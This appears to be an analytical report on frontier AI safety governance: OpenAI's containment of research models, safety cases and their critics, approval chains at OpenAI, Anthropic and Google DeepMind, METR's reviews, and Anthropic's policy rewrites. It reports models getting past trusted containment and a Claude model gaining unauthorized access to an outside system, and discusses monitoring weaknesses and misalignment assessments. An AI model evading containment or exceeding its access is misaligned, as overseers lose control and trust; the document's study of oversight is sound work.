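During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It says strict controls are needed at this stage because the models have not finished their safety training, may work in much larger groups than customers would use (10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem), and take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, the output of frontier research models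 also stops.

OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. Beforehand, it tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. It also applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that public users will face. These measures go further than OpenAI's governance framework, whose clause on internal use is mainly about models that get around human oversight.

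Before release, the company runs more safety tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews alerts from internal use for changes in behavior. After release, investigators can look for misuse that is visible only across several accounts.

A company cannot reuse the safety case for one stage unchanged at the next stage. If the company in the example let its staff use the model outside the isolated environment, it would lose the containment layer. Even if the other layers remained independent and as good as before, the chance of failure would rise from one in 5,000 to one in 200. To deploy the model internally, the company would need much better evidence about the model's disposition, or much better monitoring.

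### Objections to safety cases

People who have to argue that a run is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Some critics also argue that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. The practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, because someone whose system has not failed cannot easily tell whether the safety case was the reason.

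OpenAI's dissent report addresses this bias, but it depends on staff feeling free to criticize. Three days after OpenAI published the guidelines, the press reported that it had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three deny mishandling sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had fired them over a "significant breach of trust", not for speaking up about safety.

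Whoever is right, an employee who has to write a dissent may now wonder what is allowed. A framework can help by rotating the job among employees, so that criticism is a duty rather than a personal choice. It should also specify what the author may share with outsiders and require that the dissent go to the board committee unedited.

The evidence is also open to doubt because it comes from the company that wants to proceed. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders cannot confirm that the system under inspection is the one they are using, or that a test transcript is complete. Tang wants tests that the public can replay, much as people can already check that an operating system's published components match the product. OpenAI's guidelines require records that nobody can alter, which would reveal later tampering but not whether the company had avoided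 running an awkward test. Buhl and colleagues argue that making developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe is efficient because they know those systems best. That is a good reason for the developer to write the case, but reviewers should still be able to choose some of the tests.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to let work continue, and Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval. Long, who works among safety engineers, says they usually assess a system in its intended use and under expected conditions, and that it isn't clear how to apply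 their methods to highly capable AI. In a training run, the model itself may try to get around the safeguards.

The numbers support Westover. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to confirm a limit of one in ten million per year from experience alone. Even the one in 1,000 limit for the training run would take 3,000 comparable runs without an escape. Estimates this low have to come from multiplying guesses about separate layers, and a shared weakness distorts that kind of estimate the most.

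The best reply is that the developer bears the burden of proof, so if science cannot support the top claim, the run should wait. There is some evidence that a company can do this. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. But OpenAI made that decision itself and could have chosen to go ahead. Learning from smaller runs also has limits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, as arguing that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures".

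A narrow claim is also easier to support. A company does not need to understand how a model thinks to test whether staff stop a staged escape within 30 minutes. A claim about every use of a released model depends much more on the model's disposition. Safety cases are therefore more credible for a short run in a sealed environment than for release, although the July breach showed that capable models can get past containment their developer trusted.

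Westover also objects that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late, because thieves could already have stolen the methods used to build the model. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply to training, but a convincing safety case for a training run would not show that the company's research is secure. Westover would prefer blunt limits for now, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power that companies use for that research.

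Such limits will sometimes stop safe work, but they are much easier to check and leave a company little room to persuade itself that a run is safe. A framework can combine limits with safety cases by capping how much larger a run may be than the last one with an approved case, and requiring a new case for every run within the cap. A company could still start a dangerous run on the basis of a weak argument, but the cap would limit how large that run could be.

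## Who approves each step and who checks the approval

The people who write a safety case usually want the work to go ahead, and the executives who decide whether to approve it may want the same. A framework can guard against this bias by having different people write the case, criticize it and rule on it, and by making sure someone else learns what they did.

### Six roles

A framework has to specify who prepares the evidence, who challenges it, and who decides. It also has to specify who can overrule the decision, who can stop work immediately without calling a meeting, and who learns of the decision and the reasons for it. Most problems arise when the person who decides also holds another role.

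| Second role | What fails when the person who decides also holds it |
|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | Tests that might give an awkward result never take place |
| Challenging the evidence | Nobody presses an objection that the decider has already dismissed |
| Overruling the decision | An appeal goes back to the person who made the mistake |
| Stopping work at once | The only person who can stop the work is the one who approved it |
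| Informing others | The board and the public hear the decider's version of events |

Combining other roles also causes problems. If one officer both interprets the rules and hears complaints about breaches, that officer will hear complaints about their own bad interpretations.

A small company cannot find six separate people, but it can let many people stop work and require someone outside the project to approve the restart. A mistaken restart could do far more harm than a mistaken stop, which usually delays work by a few hours.

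### OpenAI's chain

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company makes decisions such as its September 2026 rating of Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. Staff run automated tests with pass marks set beforehand and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study. In Astra's case, OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran further tests between its first warning in August and the final rating.

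Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend deployment, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest other conditions. Its recommendation goes to the company's leadership, which can reject it.

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release, but it has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and it approves the descriptions of how each harm might come about. Its members are leaders from across the company. In the framework, OpenAI asks them to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is an odd request to make of people whose job is to object.

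The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee relies heavily on the leadership and the advisory group to tell it about such concerns.

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are stricter than its document on releases. If the company follows both, any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run, but the advisory group cannot stop a release even if all its members agree.

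### Anthropic's chain

At Anthropic, the main document behind a decision is the Risk Report. For the August 2026 edition, the company's policy required its experts to draft the report and colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the criticism then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two officials make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

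The policy then requires the executives to share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of the shareholders that elects some of the company's directors. Sharing the criticism is a good rule because it shows the directors which objections the executives chose to leave unresolved, but the directors learn of the decision only after it has been made.

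The Responsible Scaling Officer seems able to block a step because the policy calls for both signatures, but Anthropic doesn't specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the two signatories disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports of breaches. An officer who read a rule too loosely could approve a launch based on that reading and then receive the complaint about it.

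Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but still argue that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the executives' approval of the Risk Report is not enough, and the board and the trust must approve it too. Requiring more approval for the most worrying decisions makes sense, but the executives can avoid it by concluding that the risk is low.

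Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so Anthropic makes many decisions between them. In the next report, it has to explain how it decided to use its riskiest models internally in the meantime, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The board can learn from any mistakes this reveals, but too late to prevent them.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published less about its chain of approval. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan went to "appropriate" governance bodies for approval. Google's examples were the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. A model that reached a critical level could not be generally released until the appropriate body found its safety case adequate.

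A council could therefore block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But outsiders could not tell from the framework which council would rule on a particular model, or whether an executive could overrule that council. The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how well the company carried out the framework, so it might have had to judge its own approvals.

| Who | Power over a step | When they act |
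|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Before release |
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | Before release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, and can delay a launch | Whenever it learns of a problem |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide together | On each Risk Report |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learn of the decision; must approve it if it depends heavily on comparison with other developers | Usually afterwards |
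| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Approve plans and safety cases | Before general release |

Each of these boards can normally overrule or replace its chief executive, whatever the framework says. But the board has to know that something is wrong, and employees are often the first to know.

### Staff who report a breach

Anthropic's policy has the more detailed clause on reporting. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or by name, and can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, update the board every quarter on all reports (including unsubstantiated ones), and protect those who make them from retaliation. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally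 whether something might be a breach. This should help people who have noticed something odd but aren't ready to accuse anyone.

Employees can make little use of a reporting channel if they don't know what the company has decided. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, its policy required it to give all of those staff the full version. The company had a security reason for the change, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

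OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a concern under a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to track and investigate reports and correct confirmed breaches. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Unlike Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's does not itself require anyone to tell the board about a complaint.

Both policies mainly protect people who complain inside the company, but the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed is about information that allegedly went to an outside safety organization. A drafter should therefore specify what information staff may give an external reviewer and protect them from retaliation for sharing it. State law adds some protection, but employees shouldn't need a lawyer to know whether they can safely answer a reviewer's question.

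### What a Risk Report contains

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks it can go on building and deploying its models. Each report covers the possible catastrophes, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards in place, and the estimated remaining risk. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk and disclose noteworthy departures from the practices it previously described.

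The August 2026 edition builds its section on misaligned AI around eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well find errors in a long argument, but it is a poor independent critic of an argument about whether models like it can be trusted.

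Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. Since July, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

### When outsiders must review it

Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The redactions in its public version must also be so significant that readers could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the second condition is met.

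The first condition is the weak one because only Anthropic's own conclusion can satisfy it, and the company has found that threshold very hard to apply. The condition also leaves out the other dangers. The rule would not require a review of a report on a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, however much of the report Anthropic redacted. The trust can fill this gap because it has had the power to request a review of any Risk Report since April 2026.

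Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust has to approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid, so a team that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies does not qualify. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company.

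The policy does not specify who pays the reviewer. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. A commercial reviewer would need a fee, and a drafter could require the company to pay it into a fund that the trust controls.

Required reviews usually come after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to hold these reviews before the board's, which would help most when the board has to give its own approval.

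Even a late review can change what a company says. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) judged that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic planned changes to the text, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of them, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded.

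### METR's review of October 2026

METR's most instructive review so far covers the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic began giving METR that month.

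Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented it. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

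This support is much weaker than the agreement about low risk might suggest. A case that depends on models' limited ability weakens as models become more capable, and by METR's own measurements, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The review appeared on October 20, a little over three months after the July 15 date of the models it covered. Time horizons could have nearly doubled while the reviewers were assessing the older models.

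The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful outsider would have concluded from the public report alone.

This can happen without any intention to mislead, even when each redaction is reasonable. Suppose a company's monitoring caught six of ten recorded incidents and missed four. The company publishes five of the successes but only one of the failures, because the other three failures would teach people how to avoid the monitoring. A reader of the public version sees a success rate of five in six, or 83 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent.

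Someone who has only the public documents can check whether the conclusions follow from the published evidence and whether the company kept its promises on time. They cannot tell whether the published examples are typical, which matters most for claims about how well a safeguard works. Companies could help by publishing totals, such as the number of incidents their monitoring missed, even when they cannot publish the cases.

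Reviewers who see the internal report are in a better position, but they still depend on what the company knew and chose to write down. In August 2026, while Anthropic's staff were assembling records of model activity to share with METR, they found a set that their earlier search had missed, which included a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorized access to an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, that found no other cases as serious. If METR had asked only for the company's summary of its incidents, the summary would probably have been incomplete.

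### What reviewers may publish

The terms of the October review gave METR less freedom to publish than Anthropic's own policy gives reviewers. For a required review, the policy only bars reviewers from disclosing confidential information, whereas the October terms let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used it, readers might never have learned that the review existed, so one favorable case is weak evidence of how the company would treat a more damaging review.

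METR had better terms for its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which it published in November.

| | Review required by the policy | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers see | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | The internal report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| What Anthropic can keep out of print | Confidential information | Any part, or the whole review | Any information that is not public |
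| What Anthropic removed | Depends on the case | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because evidence that research is speeding up may also show how to speed it up. Readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, though they can tell how much from the list.

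The greater access also revealed a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Because a company can be wrong about whether its models have crossed a threshold, it should not be the only judge of whether it needs a reviewer.

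### Access and independence

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

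OpenAI's version, which began a month later, seems more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have access like an employee's. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that their access is very narrow. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages.

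According to Apollo Research, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the people a reviewer most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An early program can reasonably start small, but letting staff approach reviewers in confidence would burden OpenAI very little.

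More access doesn't make a reviewer independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest cover relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building.

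METR's published reviews have twice found the reasoning in an Anthropic report inadequate, which is evidence that METR is not too close to the company to criticize it, though nobody can know whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a training run or a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. A framework could at least fix the length of a reviewer's term and require the company to announce and explain any early termination. METR's draft framework goes further by requiring third-party approval, which gives an outsider the power to hold up training.

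## Changing the rules after they have been agreed

An outside reviewer can hold a company only to the rules in force at the time, and the company can change those rules. If it can change them at will, its promises bind it only until they become hard to keep. But a framework that nobody can change will soon be wrong. For example, Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own, but the testers soon had better tasks and used those instead. Anthropic later acknowledged that, on one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first.

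A good amendment rule makes it easy to correct this kind of mistake but hard to drop a promise just because it has become inconvenient. Anthropic's policy is the best case to study because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

### Anthropic's promise to halt, 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. The promise lasted through version 2.2, in which Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But the company changed several of the conditions attached to the promise.

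Williams and Freund quote the successive clauses to show that the exception for competitors became much wider. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Having a competitor with weaker safeguards is quite ordinary, unlike the original emergency, which few readers would have expected to happen.

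Version 2.0 also changed what triggered stronger safeguards. In version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help automatically needed them. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the stricter standard. Under version 2.0, the ability led to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also added a threshold for the ability to do AI research. It stopped specifying tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

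Version 2.1, released in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.

In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a single footnote. The level 3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. That is plausible, but the timing was poor, because Anthropic relaxed the standard at most 17 days before it first had to meet it. The change took effect on May 14, 2025, when all of the company's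 models were still at level 2, and it activated level 3 before the end of the month.

### What version 3.0 replaced

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to halt with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Five months and four smaller updates later, the main differences from the old policy were these:

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
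|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| Competitors lack safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Anthropic must protect the weights from theft by states | Anthropic recommends similar security to the industry |
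| AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has made the risk of misaligned goals acceptable | No threshold at this level |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They add that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not carry out its own plans. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

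Anthropic hopes that the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will keep up some of the pressure that the old promise put on staff. It may revise the goals but promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. In April, after launching its experimental security projects, Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects. The October edition includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Outsiders can use the Roadmap to check whether Anthropic is doing the work it planned, but Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

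### When Anthropic still has to delay

An appendix to the new policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
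- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic must at least match their safeguards and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these clauses requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead should be uncommon. The second clause requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 70 percent chance of providing that evidence, all four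 would provide it only 24 percent of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

The clauses could still do some good, because if a competitor improves its safeguards and proves that it has, Anthropic may have to do the same. Under the old exception, a competitor could affect Anthropic's safeguards only by having worse ones.

### Anthropic's reasons

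Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to convince others of the danger, the US political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND, which judges that the strictest of its own five security levels, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic says that it could have defined its upper levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

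It also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research. This is a real problem, but it is a better reason for an exception that applies when competitors are careless than for removing the general rule. Anthropic already had such an exception.

Williams and Freund consider two alternatives the company had. It could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the promise openly and adding Risk Reports and a Roadmap seems to them the best of the three options.

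They still worry that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment will not provoke the reaction that a pause would have, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They also worry that other companies may cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. And they think Anthropic could have made some easy unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. Those promises would not depend on competitors, so the collective problem does not justify leaving them out.

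### Whether the rewrite broke a promise

Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

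Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* think this understates what happened. One recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Another calls the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had based career decisions on. That critic had expected a "living document" to adjust its safeguards as the company learned more, but not to lose its if-then commitments. A third argument is that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can remove the condition for a pause whenever it likes.

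Karnofsky replies that he always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy. He had hoped if-then commitments would lead to regulation, and was not counting on a company to pause voluntarily. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and who relied on it. The last point is fair, since most of the evidence in the discussion is people's recollections of private conversations.

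The critics' case doesn't depend on those conversations, though. The written exception allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. Version 3.0 describes a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, then adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Even a reader who had studied the exception closely would not have expected Anthropic to remove the promise in February 2026. The company had the right to change its policy, and the new policy may be more honest, but Anthropic broke the promise as most readers would reasonably have understood it.

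### The first threshold under the new rules

The rewrite made a practical difference within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

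Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least enough security to stop states from stealing a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic now recommends roughly this kind of security to the industry. Its own plans for when a model reaches that capability include ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical development work, and using AI to search those records for threats. It can keep training models while it carries out these plans.

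The comparison is inexact because the old threshold described what a model could do, while the November finding rests partly on a forecast. But under the cautious default Anthropic applied to Opus 4, an uncertain assessment of Mythos 5.2 might not have been enough.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic alone decides when the delay starts and ends, as with its pause on releases, whereas the old policy was supposed to settle such questions in advance.

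Version 3.4 seems to be the latest. Zinner still treated it as the current policy on November 12, and Amodei described the steps he announced at the end of the month as voluntary.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information supporting that claim.

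These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old exception, but they may restrain OpenAI less than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 98 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could weaken its filters to 61 percent and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that weakening them adds little to the overall risk, because attackers can already use the rival's model. This argument is easier to make when the rival's release is more dangerous.

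If a third company has the same clause, it can also drop to 61 percent. The clause would not start an endless race, because it does not let anyone fall below the worst developer, but it lets that developer's standard spread. If the rival later improves its filters to 95 percent, the two companies that followed it down will have the weaker filters, and OpenAI's clause sets no date for restoring the old requirements.

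Such a clause may still be worth having, because a company without one may respond to a careless rival by rewriting its whole framework. Public acknowledgment also at least tells outsiders what has changed and why. A better version would require someone outside the company to confirm the rival's release, would limit how far the company may lower its safeguards, and would restore them automatically after a few months or as soon as the rival improves its own.

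### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it seems not to have published a replacement by early December. Its guidelines for training runs and its November account of safeguards are stricter than the framework in places, but OpenAI can change them without a formal amendment.

OpenAI is also rewriting its rules for Critical models while it has one, Astra. The new version may well be stricter. Readers can judge this by whether it still requires adequate safeguards before development of a Critical model continues, and whether Astra has to meet the old requirements, the new ones or both. OpenAI could answer the second question now by announcing that the old rules apply until the new ones take effect.

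### Making amendment harder to abuse

A drafter can start by separating the framework's details from its promises. Staff should be able to replace a test with a better one as long as they record the change. Stricter rules should take effect at once. The protections below are for changes that weaken a threshold, a safeguard or a condition for halting.

| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI's governance framework | METR's draft |
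|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | On or before the day a change takes effect | Within 30 days after a change | On the day a change takes effect |
| Record of changes | Changelog, with marked-up comparisons for some versions | The changes and the reasons for them | List of changes and links to earlier versions |
| Approval | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board committee, "for oversight" | A committee, at least two weeks ahead |

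None of the three guarantees the public any time to object before a change takes effect. Thirty days would be reasonable for a change that weakens the rules. Requiring the same wait for every change would be a nuisance. Anthropic's four updates after version 3.0 came about 34 days apart on average, so it would nearly always have had one pending.

Somebody then has to decide which changes weaken the rules, which can be difficult. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross the threshold by giving significant help to a capable team, but now it has to substitute for scarce experts, which is harder. But the weapons previously had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough. The simplest solution is to treat a mixed change as a weakening unless an outside reviewer disagrees.

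Published comparisons matter most for large changes, which is where Anthropic's are weakest. As of May 2026, its policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, and the changelog entry for 3.0 has only two sentences and refers readers to a blog post. Because a marked-up text is hard to read after a complete rewrite, the company should instead list every old commitment next to its replacement, or state that the commitment was dropped. Anthropic does something similar for its Roadmap, with an archive that preserves the original wording and target date of goals it has completed or significantly changed.

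Requiring outside consent to changes would be the strongest protection, but none of the three documents does so. Anthropic only has to consult its trust about policy changes. The trust already approves the company's external reviewers, so giving it a veto over changes that weaken the rules would be a small step. The trust could still make a poor decision, but the executives would have to persuade a body that does not answer to them.

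A framework should also forbid weakening a rule while the company is testing a model against it. No leading developer seems to have adopted this protection, and Anthropic's history shows why it would help. The footnote of May 2025 is one example. Another is version 3.0, which abolished the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher two weeks after Anthropic had hesitantly placed Claude Opus 4.6 below it. That change did little harm because Anthropic had already published its report on sabotage, but the next company to do this may not have published anything. A drafter could require each model to meet the rules in force when its training began and any stricter ones adopted later.

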